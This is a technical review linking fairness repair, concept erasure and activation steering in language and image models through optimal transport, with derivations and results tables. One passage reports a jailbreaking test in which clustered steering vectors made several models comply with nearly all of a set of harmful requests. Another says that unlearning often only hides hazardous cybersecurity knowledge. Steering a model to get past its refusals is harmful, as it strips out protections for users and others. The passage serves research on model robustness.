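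In tests on three data sets, most of the fair representations produced by three existing types of method fell well below this limit, while decision rules with separate, partly random thresholds for each group came close to it. This suggests that the existing methods often do considerably more damage than necessary. But the threshold rules used people's group membership, and not all of the existing methods were designed to reduce both kinds of gap.

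### Exact fairness without a trade-off

By contrast, *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) looks for data on which fairness requires no loss of accuracy. It calls a distribution ideal if the best classifier for it is automatically fair, however different mistakes are weighted, and searches for the ideal distribution closest to the original data. This does not contradict the lower limits, because it changes their premises.

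The most important change is that the ideal distributions in their theorems have equal base rates, so Zhao and Gordon's limit is zero and the theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola does not apply. If the original base rates differ, an engineer can first equalise them by weighting some people more than others. But this does not change the base rates among the people the classifier is later used on.

The attribute also stays readable. The classifier receives each person's group, and the groups' distributions can be far apart. Suppose that in one group, people who fail a course average 400 points on an entrance test and those who pass average 500, both with a standard deviation of 50. In the other group, the averages are 600 and 800, both with a standard deviation of 100. If half of each group pass, these data meet the paper's conditions. Cut-offs of 450 and 700 give both groups the same error rates,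 even though the scores usually reveal the group. Sharma and colleagues do not require every possible classifier to be fair, because that would force the groups' distributions to be nearly identical, which they call "absurd". Complete erasure also requires the distributions to match this closely.

Their theory also assumes that the data follow bell curves and that each combination of group and outcome is moved separately. Moving records with different outcomes further apart can make the outcomes easier to predict, so accuracy on the new distribution may rise. Nobody could do this for new applicants whose outcomes are unknown, because processing a record cannot add information about its outcome.

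Exact fairness holds only on the ideal distribution. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal distribution from the original, the classifier's error rate on the original data can differ from its error rate on the ideal data by up to $\sqrt{2D}$, and the gap between the groups' true positive rates can reach $\sqrt{8D}$. In the worst case, a divergence of only 0.02 allows a difference of 20 percentage points in error and a gap of 40 points between the groups, so the guarantee is weak outside the ideal distribution.

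Sharma and colleagues tested the approach on representations of biographies from the language model Llama-2 7B. It narrowed the gap between men and women in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly, while accuracy stayed in the same range as with the other methods, 77 to 79 percent. The lower limits allow this, because a classifier can be equally successful for men and women within each profession even if the representations still reveal gender.

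Another test steered Llama-3 8B towards joyful film reviews. Steering worked less well for horror films than for comedies. A moderate adjustment to the steering direction strengthened the effect on horror reviews, but too large an adjustment weakened it.

### Which limits apply to language models

The limits on surviving information hold for any representation without a trace of the attribute, including a language model's activations, however the method works and however complicated the model is. The same is true of Zhao and Gordon's theorem and the theorem by Matsui Smola and Smola, both for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. The guarantees of exact fairness, however, depend on the shape of the distributions.

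The limits describe the best possible downstream model. Without retraining, a network's later layers cannot do better, and they may do much worse if the altered activations are unlike those they received in training.

For language models, the limit on the task is more informative than the limit on the whole representation, because an activation's entropy depends on how many digits the computer stores. The fraction of that entropy destroyed by erasure therefore means little. A yes-or-no answer avoids this problem because its entropy is the same however many digits are stored.

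The main restriction on these limits is that they assume the attribute is completely removed. Linear erasure can leave a total variation distance close to 1 between the groups, in which case the minimum error under Zhao and Gordon's theorem is close to zero. A linear method may therefore preserve accuracy only because it has not fully hidden the attribute.

Complete removal must also cover everything the downstream model receives. The later layers of a language model combine activations from many tokens, so erasing the attribute from each token separately can leave it readable from several tokens together. Similarly, repairing test scores one column at a time can leave sex readable from two scores together. The lower limits then do not apply in full, because the attribute has not been completely removed.

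## Are concept erasure and steering the same operation as fairness repair?

The limits on how much information survives apply to every method, but stretched score gaps and half-hidden attributes are side effects of particular transport maps. These side effects carry over to language models only if the maps used there are similar. They are similar for bell-curve distributions, where one formula gives total repair, a strict form of concept erasure and the standard steering vector. But engineers apply that formula to a running model for different purposes and with less information, and these differences matter more than the shared formula.

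### The steering vector as a transport map

A normal distribution, the bell curve in any number of dimensions, has a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Let the activations of group 0 have mean $m_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and those of group 1 have $m_1$ and $\Sigma_1$. The map that turns the first distribution into the second with the least squared movement is

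$$T(x)=m_1+A\,(x-m_0),\qquad A=\Sigma_0^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself. The map carries one centre to the other and stretches the cloud of points around it into the target's shape. For a single number, $A$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations. Moving the men's invented SAT scores onto the women's distribution gives $550+2\,(x-400)$.

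If the two covariances are equal, nothing needs stretching and the map becomes

$$T(x)=x+(m_1-m_0).$$

This is the usual steering vector, the difference between two average activations. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* uses this result to criticise the standard method, which implicitly assumes that the two clouds of activations have the same shape. A constant shift is the optimal map whenever one distribution is an exact shifted copy of the other, even if neither is normal.

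*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) justifies the same vector without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. It requires only that the moved group end up with the other group's mean and that its activations change as little as possible. The average move must then be $m_1-m_0$, and the average squared length of the moves can't be smaller than the squared length of the average move. Shifting every activation by $m_1-m_0$ reaches that minimum. Without an assumption about shape, however, only the means are guaranteed to match. The paper also derives the best affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) for matching both means and covariances, which is the formula for $T$ above.

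An invented example in two dimensions shows the difference. Group 0 has its mean at $(0,0)$, and its coordinates are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 each. Group 1 has its mean at $(4,0)$, variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, so its points form a long cloud with a standard deviation of 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. The formula gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The steering vector sends the point $(1,1)$ to $(5,1)$, while the full map sends it to $(7,3)$. Both send $(1,-1)$ to $(5,-1)$, because the two clouds are equally wide in that direction. The full map moves the points in group 0 by an average squared distance of 20, of which the shift between the means accounts for 16 and the stretching for 4.

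### LEACE and the matching of means

LEACE, the linear erasure method that reduced the gender gap in predicting professions, relies on the theorem that a linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if every group has the same mean. Here, learning means minimising a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, and the average of a convex loss is never below the loss at the average output. If all groups share a mean, the classifier therefore can't achieve a lower loss than it would by giving the same output for every input.

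The guarantee does not rule out every linear rule that predicts group membership. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while in the other group nine people in ten score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression cannot use the score to predict the group. But a rule that assigns every score above one half to the second group correctly classifies everyone in the first group and 90 percent of the second. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also still get rankings right when the means are equal.

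Many maps equalise the means, including one that sends every activation to zero. *LEACE* derives the affine map that does so with the least squared change:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups this simplifies. Write $\delta=m_1-m_0$ for the steering vector and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of all the data together. Then

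$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

LEACE thus moves every activation parallel to the steering vector. The fraction, a linear score for how much the activation resembles group 1, determines how far and which way it moves.

A common shortcut in steering is to delete an activation's component along a unit vector $s$, which gives $x-\langle x,s\rangle s$. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this is the same as LEACE when the data have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the shortcut usually changes them more than necessary.

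When the group of each activation is known, a smaller change is enough. A variant in the *LEACE* paper subtracts the mean of the activation's own group and adds the overall mean:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-m_g+\mu.$$

For groups with equal covariances, this is already total repair. For normal distributions with unequal covariances, *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) achieves total repair with Quadratic LEACE, which moves each group to the barycenter with its own transport map so that all groups have the same mean and covariance. The barycenter of normal distributions is also normal, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) gives its mean as the weighted average of the groups' means.

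Xu and Strohmer do essentially the same thing for fairness, using affine maps that are exact for normally distributed data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also uses per-group maps to the barycenter, but to make models forget, so here erasure and repair are the same calculation.

One-way steering also moves points along the same paths as total repair. *Consistent Optimal Transport with Empirical Conditional Measures* (2023) computes the barycenter of two groups by stopping partway along the map from one to the other. When the groups are the same size, total repair stops halfway, so the point $(1,1)$ goes to $(4,2)$ instead of $(7,3)$, where steering would send it, and points from group 1 move halfway in the opposite direction.

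The table shows the result of applying each of these maps to the example. Before any change, the best possible guess of a point's group is right 95 percent of the time.

| Operation | Uses the group? | Where (1, 1) from group 0 goes | Mean squared movement, both groups | Best guess of the group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the component along $\delta$ | No | (0, 1) | 11 | 68% |
| LEACE | No | (2.67, 1) | 5.67 | 68% |
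| LEACE with known groups | Yes | (3, 1) | 4 | 74% |
| Total repair | Yes | (4, 2) | 5 | 50% |
| Steering vector, group 0 only | Yes | (5, 1) | 8 | 74% |
| Full map, group 0 only | Yes | (7, 3) | 10 | 50% |
| Steering vector, everyone | No | (5, 1) | 16 | 95% |

Total repair hides the group completely and still moves the points less than LEACE, which only equalises the means. Knowing the group saves more movement here than the weaker goal does. (LEACE leaves less to guess from than its variant with known groups because it flattens the cloud onto a line, which also destroys other information.)

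The last row, adding one vector to every activation, is the procedure engineers use most often. It shifts both groups by the same amount, so the attribute stays exactly as readable as before. Any effect the vector has on the model's behaviour therefore doesn't come from hiding the attribute.

### Better maps for real activations

Activations have thousands of coordinates, and engineers usually have a few hundred example sentences. A covariance matrix for 3,000 coordinates has about 4.5 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from so few sentences. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, therefore treat each coordinate separately. Their method, Activation Transport, sorts the $n$ source values $a_{(1)}\le\dots\le a_{(n)}$ and the $n$ target values $b_{(1)}\le\dots\le b_{(n)}$, pairs them by rank and fits a straight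 line through the pairs:

$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta,\qquad \omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)(b_{(i)}-\bar b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)^2},\qquad \beta=\bar b-\omega\bar a.$$

This map is the rank matching that Feldman and colleagues used to repair single columns, restricted to a linear function. Rodríguez and colleagues show that eight earlier steering methods are also linear maps, and that six of them fix $\omega$ at 1, so they only shift values. In the language model Gemma2-2B, the standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences differed, which a shift cannot correct. In Rodríguez and colleagues' method, the strength setting $\lambda$ is the fraction of the distance from $a$ to $T(a)$ that each value moves, exactly as in geometric repair. When suppressing a behaviour, they also leave values outside the range seen during fitting unchanged, because the map is least reliable there.

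Mapping each coordinate separately has the same weakness as column-by-column repair. In the example, each coordinate of group 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, so the separate maps send $(1,-1)$ to about $(6.24,-2.24)$. Each value is ordinary for group 1, but the combination is unusual because it lies 3.2 standard deviations from the centre along the narrow direction of the cloud, compared with 1.4 for the point that the full map produces. Later layers that respond to combinations of coordinates may treat such an activation as outside the distribution they were trained on.

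#### Several layers

A change at one layer alters the input of every later layer. Activation Transport deals with this by fitting the first layer's map and running the model with that map in place before fitting the second. The LEACE paper uses the same order to erase an attribute from every layer.

Applying maps at many layers in sequence can make a model unstable, even if each map is optimal for its own layer. At certain layers of some models, repeated LEACE made activations grow until the computation failed. Plain projections never did this, although they disturbed the models more on average. The remedy was to mix LEACE with a plain projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance, and any such mixture still gives the groups equal means.

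Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, blame layer-by-layer fitting for poor results on new inputs. Their method, LinEAS, trains the maps of all layers together by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}W_2^2\big(\xi_{\ell j},\,\eta_{\ell j}\big).$$

Here $\xi_{\ell j}$ is the distribution of coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ when the steered model reads source texts, and $\eta_{\ell j}$ is the distribution when the unsteered model reads target texts. An early map that distorts a later layer's distributions now increases the sum. But the sum still compares one coordinate at a time, so it can reach zero even when the coordinates' joint distribution is wrong.

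#### Several kinds of example

A single average can also obscure the different forms a concept takes. Suppose harmful requests about weapons cluster at $(0,0)$ and those about fraud at $(10,0)$, while the nearest clusters of harmless requests are at $(0,4)$ and $(10,-4)$. If all the clusters are the same size, both overall means are $(5,0)$ and the steering vector is zero. Matching each harmful cluster to the nearest harmless one would move the weapons cluster up by 4 and the fraud cluster down by 4.

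*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* does this by splitting each set of activations into clusters with centres $a_i$ and $b_j$. A transport plan $P$ states how much weight goes from each source cluster to each target cluster. An activation then moves by a weighted average of the shifts between matched centres:

$$T(x)=x+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\frac{P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)}{\sum_{p,q}P_{pq}\,k(x,a_p)}\,(b_j-a_i),\qquad k(x,a)=e^{-\lVert x-a\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

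The weights $k$ are larger for nearby clusters, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The method assumes that all clusters are round to keep the estimates manageable, so it reduces to a plain shift within each cluster.

In a test of getting models to comply with harmful requests, the clustered version succeeded on 102 of 104 requests with Gemma2-9B, compared with 95 for a single vector. It also did better on the six other models tested, but usually by only a few requests. For at least one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, the reported result uses whichever number of clusters scored highest in a sweep, so some of the gain may come from that choice.

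Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, object that earlier transport methods give every example sentence the same weight, including those that barely express the concept. Their method estimates how much training on a sentence would raise the model's probability of finishing a text in the intended way, and gives influential sentences more weight in the target distribution. Their transport plan splits one sentence's weight among several partners, much as del Barrio and colleagues split people when groups were unequal. They report better steering than earlier transport methods on toxicity, truthfulness and introducing chosen topics, with little loss of general ability.

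Fairness repair cannot use this idea, because a repair that gave less weight to women whose records were untypical of women would fail those women.

#### Activations that should stay put

Gaintseva and colleagues address the effect of steering on concepts that nobody meant to change. Doubling the subtraction in LEACE reflects activations across the middle, which turns horses into motorcycles and also motorcycles into horses. Their method, MidSteer, turns a source concept $s$ into a target concept $t$ without the reverse exchange. Let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be the covariances between the activations and labels for each concept. For one pair of concepts their solution simplifies to

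$$f(x)=x+\beta\,(c_t-c_s)\,\frac{c_s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c_s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_s}.$$

At strength $\beta=1$, this map makes the smallest squared change of any affine map that gives the source label the target label's original covariance with the representations. Setting $c_t$ to zero gives LEACE, and setting it to $-c_s$ gives the reflection. Covariance grows with how common a concept is, so the map moves the source's mean exactly onto the target's only if the two concepts are equally common in the data.

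In tests on the image generator SDXL, all three methods turned requested horses into motorcycles. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle in the first place, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with both the plain reflection and the one based on LEACE. With MidSteer, it stayed at 70.7.

### Where the analogy breaks

| | Fairness repair | Concept erasure | Steering |
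|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hide the group | Hide the attribute | Change what the model does |
| Destination | The barycenter | A common mean, sometimes the barycenter | The region of the wanted behaviour |
| Group of each point | Usually on record | Needed for fitting, seldom known afterwards | Ignored or guessed |
| What matches at full strength | Whole distributions | Usually only means | Means, or each coordinate separately |
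| Data for fitting | A sample of the population | Labelled texts | Contrasting sets of prompts |
| Downstream model | Usually retrained | Fixed or retrained | The later layers, fixed |

Where representations are moved to matters because a model may need the attribute that an engineer wants to suppress. Singh and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from other text might produce more toxic text, since it would have lost the means to avoid it. A bank has no comparable need to know an applicant's sex. Moving both groups to the middle is therefore the wrong operation for toxicity, and it would also push the representations of harmless text halfway towards those of toxic text.

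But one-way steering can serve as repair. Singh and colleagues moved the representations of men's biographies onto those of women before training a classifier to predict professions. Matching both means and covariances narrowed the gender gap more than matching means alone.

For this, Singh and colleagues needed to know which biographies to move, so they trained a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8 percent accuracy. A bank can look up an applicant's sex, and Zhou and Mareček's group-blind repair is an exception for organisations that can't. But a language model has no record of whether its next sentence will be toxic. To control toxicity while the model was writing, Singh and colleagues moved an activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, which worked better than using a trained classifier.

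Even an accurate classifier can often select the wrong activations when the unwanted behaviour is rare. If 1 percent of activations belong to the source group and the classifier is right 96.8 percent of the time for both groups, about three quarters of the activations it selects should not be moved. A steering vector pushes these beyond the target region. In the two-dimensional example, a typical point of group 1 at $(4,0)$ would end up at $(8,0)$.

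*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no guess with a logistic regression that sets a steering strength between 0 and 1 for each input. One version learns these strengths jointly with the maps. When it was trained only to move the source texts, the strength was almost 1 for every input, because nothing discouraged unnecessary moves. The method therefore also penalises any change to texts that already belong to the target group.

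Equal means are enough for linear erasure, but they guarantee much less than total repair, which constrains every later model. Steering has to work on only one downstream model, the rest of the network, so its success depends on how those layers respond. Matching whole distributions may be more than steering requires if the later layers ignore most of the differences, but it can also be insufficient.

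Gaintseva and colleagues prove that MidSteer is optimal at $\beta=1$. But when they steered the chatbot Llama-2-7B from toxicity towards helpfulness, the largest reduction they highlight came at $\beta=5$, where the average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.371 to 0.281. At that strength, the map goes far past the point where the covariances match. Unrelated abilities held up well in this test, but their theorem no longer explains why.

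The data used to fit the maps also differ. A repair map should be fitted to data from people like those it will later be applied to. Singh and colleagues fitted their toxicity map to the last token of complete sentences, then applied it at every step of text generation. They suspect this mismatch limited its effect. Activation Transport fits its map to the average over each sentence's tokens, which varies less than the single tokens the map later acts on.

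Two sets of prompts also differ in more than the intended concept. In the jailbreaking test, the harmful requests came from one collection and the ordinary instructions from another, so the difference between their means also includes any differences in topic, length and style between the collections. A transport map reproduces all of these differences. This is intended in fairness repair, because anything that distinguishes men from women in the records could reveal a person's sex. In steering, however, the engineer adds every accidental difference between the prompt sets to the model along with the intended concept.

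## What does erasing a concept destroy, and what does it leave behind?

LEACE gives every group the same average activation, which hides an attribute only from linear classifiers. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how well a more flexible classifier can still detect the attribute. They took activations from the middle layers of 13 open language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They erased three attributes from these activations, one at a time: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a short biography, and the safety of a response. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the attribute from an activation.

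### What linear erasure leaves readable

The table shows the probe's accuracy, averaged over the 13 models.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commoner answer | Probe after LEACE | Probe after LEACE and a correction for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

After LEACE, the probe still classified 92 percent of the sycophancy examples correctly in Mistral-7B, but in three Qwen2.5 models it did no better than always giving the more common answer.

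Groups with the same mean can still differ in spread. If one group's activations lie near the centre and the other's lie further out, an activation's distance from the centre reveals its group. The correction in the last column deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. This was enough to hide sycophancy, but not gender or safety. Deleting more such directions hid nothing further and began to damage other information.

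A failed probe is weak evidence that an attribute is gone, because a better probe might succeed. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe was right 53.9 percent of the time after LEACE, exactly as often as always giving the same answer. After the correction for spread, it was right 60.6 percent of the time. The correction deletes directions, which cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed information about gender that LEACE left behind.

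### The price of nonlinear erasure

Hiding an attribute from every classifier usually means removing other information too. In controlled tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* found that existing methods either left a significant amount of the attribute readable or destroyed all the other information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed the attribute gradually in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* to track the loss of other information as it builds up.

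Their method, Obliviator, needs a measure of dependence that covers nonlinear patterns, which covariance does not. Suppose everyone in one group has the value 0, while half of the other group has −1 and half has 1. The covariance between value and group is zero, but the squared value identifies the group perfectly. Obliviator therefore looks at smooth functions of the representation and of the attribute, and adds up the squared covariances between them. For $n$ people the estimate is

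$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH).$$

$K$ contains a similarity score for every pair of representations, $L$ contains one for every pair of attribute labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large if people with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With suitable similarity scores, the quantity it estimates is zero only if representation and attribute are independent. The functions have to be smooth because a sufficiently jagged function can fit a pattern to any finite sample, even pure noise.

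Some earlier methods applied one fixed nonlinear transformation to the representation and then erased the attribute linearly. This stops classifiers that are linear after that transformation, but not classifiers that apply a further nonlinear one. Obliviator instead trains a network to rewrite the representation so that it depends less on the attribute but still depends on the task label and the original representation. Including the original helps even when task labels are available, because a faint but useful signal may contribute so little to the measured dependence on the label that training would otherwise remove it. A second step then selects functions of the new representation that carry useful information and have no covariance with the attribute, and the next round starts from these functions.

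Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator preserved more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. It also lost less accuracy on representations from more capable language models, which they attribute to those models separating the attribute from the task more cleanly. If that trend continues, results from small models may overstate how much task accuracy erasure removes in large ones.

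Avitan and colleagues tested Obliviator on photographs of celebrities. They erased 40 attributes in turn, such as being male or wearing lipstick, from the representations of the image model CLIP, and checked how well classifiers could still read five other attributes. When these five were the ones least correlated with the erased attribute, Obliviator reduced a classifier for the erased attribute to guessing in 15 of the 40 cases while lowering accuracy on the other five by at most 1 percentage point on average. When the loss could be as high as 10 points, it succeeded in 38 cases. When the five were the most correlated attributes, it succeeded in 2 cases with the 1-point limit and 34 with the 10-point limit.

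On the language models, accepting a greater loss helped less. The second measure was accuracy on one related task, such as predicting profession after erasing gender. When allowed to lose at most 1 point on that task, Obliviator left the probe an average of 4.3 points above constant guessing. When allowed to lose up to 10 points, it still left 2.7. According to the paper's text, Obliviator's results were weak partly because it exceeded the permitted loss, but in the main results it stayed within the 1-point limit for all 39 combinations of model and attribute. All these tests used fixed settings, so Obliviator might do better with tuning.

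Obliviator can also change how many numbers the representation contains. A new classifier can adapt to that, but the later layers of a running language model cannot, so the method is better suited to preparing data than to steering.

### Protecting the information a task needs

Professions and gender are correlated, so erasing gender from job applications can weaken the signals that identify an applicant's profession. LEACE moves the data as little as possible, but it takes no account of which information the move destroys. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to protect a chosen task. For data $x$ with mean zero, attribute $z$ and task label $y$, their method, SPLICE, finds the matrix $P$ that changes the data least while satisfying

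$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=0,\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

LEACE already meets the first condition, the guarantee against linear classifiers. The second condition preserves the exact covariance between the representation and the task. Earlier attempts to protect a task gave up the guarantee.

An invented example shows what the second condition achieves. A representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1. Only $x_1$ is correlated with gender, and the covariances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the task label are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. LEACE replaces $x_1$ with zero, while SPLICE replaces it with $0.75\,x_2$. A fixed classifier that used to calculate $0.6\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$ now calculates

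| | Classifier's score | Covariance with the label | Correlation with the label | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | $0.8\,x_2$ | 64% of the original | 80% of the original | 1 |
| SPLICE | $1.25\,x_2$ | 100% of the original | 80% of the original | 1.56 |

How well the score predicts the label depends on their correlation, which falls by a fifth with both LEACE and SPLICE. SPLICE amplifies the signal that survives, but it cannot restore what $x_1$ contributed. Amplification can still help a fixed network that combines this signal with others, because LEACE would leave the signal too weak relative to them.

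A new linear classifier can do the amplification itself. Holstege and colleagues prove that refitting the classifier without any penalty on large weights gives exactly the same predictions after SPLICE, LEACE or any other projection that deletes the same directions. SPLICE therefore has an advantage only when the classifier is refitted with a penalty or the model stays fixed. In those cases, they report that it harms the main task less than earlier linear methods do. In language models, SPLICE removed gender stereotypes while keeping correlated facts.

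SPLICE protects only the tasks the engineer specifies, and nonlinear classifiers may still be able to predict the attribute. It also fails if the attribute and the task covary with the representation in the same direction, because no matrix can both delete and preserve that direction.

### Staying among natural activations

Engineers seldom know everything a representation is used for. Avitan and colleagues therefore also try to protect information that no one has specified, by keeping each edited activation close to activations the model naturally produces. They assume that natural activations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For sycophancy, they estimated that this surface has 34 to 53 dimensions, in models whose activations have up to 5,376 coordinates.

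Their method, MANCE, trains a nonlinear probe and finds the direction in which each activation would have to move to change the probe's guess fastest. It then looks up the nearest natural activations and the directions in which these vary. Only the part of the move that lies along those directions remains, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary a lot. If $u$ is the resulting direction, with length 1, the activation moves to

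$$x-\lambda\,\langle x,u\rangle\,u.$$

The method chooses $\lambda$ separately for each activation, so that no step is longer than a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the correction for spread.

The next table covers the 39 combinations of 13 language models and three attributes. "Hidden" means the probe came within half a percentage point of constant guessing. The average covers only the combinations where the method kept the loss on the related task within the limit.

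| Method | Loss of at most 1 point: average left readable | Hidden | Loss of at most 5 points: average left readable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 points | 5 of 39 | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 points | 13 of 39 | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without its restrictions | 5.7 points | 7 of 39 | 10.0 points | 11 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 points | 19 of 39 | 0.0 points | 34 of 39 |

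The gain was largest for gender. MANCE++ hid gender in 12 of the 13 models with a loss of at most 5 points in predicting professions, while Obliviator hid it in none within that limit. In the tests on photographs, which bring the total number of settings to 119, MANCE++ hid 15 of 40 attributes and Obliviator hid 2, with a loss of at most 1 point on the five most correlated attributes.

These results probably make MANCE++ look better than it is. For methods that work in rounds, Avitan and colleagues report the round within the limit where the attribute is least readable, and they choose it on the same test examples they use for the result. A method with 60 rounds has many chances to include one where the probe happened to fail, as it did for Gemma-3-12B, whereas LEACE has only one chance. The final probe is also smaller than the ones MANCE trains during erasure. An independent check with several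 stronger probes would be more convincing.

The gain in the third row could come from better directions, shorter steps or both, because the unrestricted version also lacks the limit on step length. Avitan and colleagues attribute the gain to staying on the surface. The unrestricted version uses a fixed $\lambda$ of 29.31, the average in MANCE++, where $\lambda$ can be large because many of the components it multiplies are tiny. Since $\lambda=1$ already deletes a component completely, applying 29.31 to a sizeable one pushes the activation far past zero.

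All of these tests measure what probes can read, and none measures what a language model writes when it runs on the edited activations. When safety was the concept erased, the loss on the related task, judging which response is more helpful, was exactly zero in most models. That would also happen if the helpfulness classifier had been guessing from the start. MANCE is also slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes per setting rather than four seconds, and it has to look up neighbours for every new input.

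### Damage to related concepts

Erasing concepts from image generators can cause clear damage. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, a collection of more than 100 concepts for testing what else a generator loses when one concept is erased. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. The methods retrain or edit the generator's weights, add small trained layers, or change how it processes prompts. None of them uses a transport map, so the results show what erasure can do to related concepts but provide little evidence about maps such as LEACE.

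The table shows how often a separate image classifier recognised the requested object after each method had erased "cat".

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tiger | Panther | Hot-air balloon | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 94% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 90% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 27% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
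| MACE | 7% | 31% | 86% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 99% | 77% | 100% | 100% |

Receler erased cats most thoroughly and did by far the most damage to tigers. Tests on only balloons and houses would have shown no damage. MACE removed cats almost as well and left most tigers recognisable, so most of Receler's damage to tigers looks avoidable. But MACE also failed to remove many kittens. If a method generalises from "cat" to every kind of cat, it may be harder to keep it from damaging tigers too.

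Receler usually did less damage than in the cat example. Averaged over ten erased objects, the classifier recognised similar objects 85 percent of the time before erasure and 64 to 66 percent of the time after Receler, ESD, MACE or AdvUnlearn. After UCE it recognised them 83 percent of the time, but UCE was also the least thorough method, leaving the erased objects recognisable in 42 percent of images.

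Erasing a concept can lower the quality of images even when they remain recognisable. After "cat" was erased, an automatic rating of how free images were from distortions fell from about 88 to between 72 and 75 for the three methods that Amara and colleagues rated. They also showed 11 people pairs of images of unerased concepts, one from the original generator and one from a generator edited with UCE. The participants generally preferred the quality of the original generator's images.

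One remedy is to specify related concepts to keep. When Amara and colleagues erased cats but listed tigers and panthers as concepts to keep, images of related animals improved but kept some distortions, and cats gradually reappeared. Erasing several names for the same thing together removed the concept more effectively and caused fewer distortions than erasing one name alone.

Editing weights can also leave a concept in place while making it harder to reach. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models after "unlearning", which here meant training intended to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

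### Shared directions or real correlations

Erasing a model's concept of cats can also damage its concept of tigers. The two concepts may share directions inside the model, so that deleting one weakens the other. They may also be correlated in the world, so that information about one is information about the other. A better method could avoid the first kind of damage, but any method that completely erases a concept must also remove some information about concepts correlated with it.

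In the celebrity photographs, wearing lipstick really is correlated with being female, at about 0.8. If half the people were men and half of all people wore lipstick, 90 percent of women and 10 percent of men would wear it, the same proportions as in the email-filter example. After complete erasure of sex, no classifier could then predict lipstick with more than 60 percent accuracy. If an experiment seemed to hide sex completely and keep lipstick readable, the probe must have missed some remaining information about sex.

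Zhao and Gordon's limit is weak for cats and tigers. Suppose 1 percent of pictures show a cat, 1 percent show a tiger and none show both. After complete erasure of whether a picture shows a cat, the error rates in recognising tigers, on pictures with and without cats, must add up to at least about 1 percentage point. The limit does not apply directly to making a generator forget cats, because that is not the same as hiding a label. Still, how often cats and tigers appear together gives no reason for the generator to lose tigers too. A likelier cause is that it uses some of the same features, such as fur and whiskers, to draw both.

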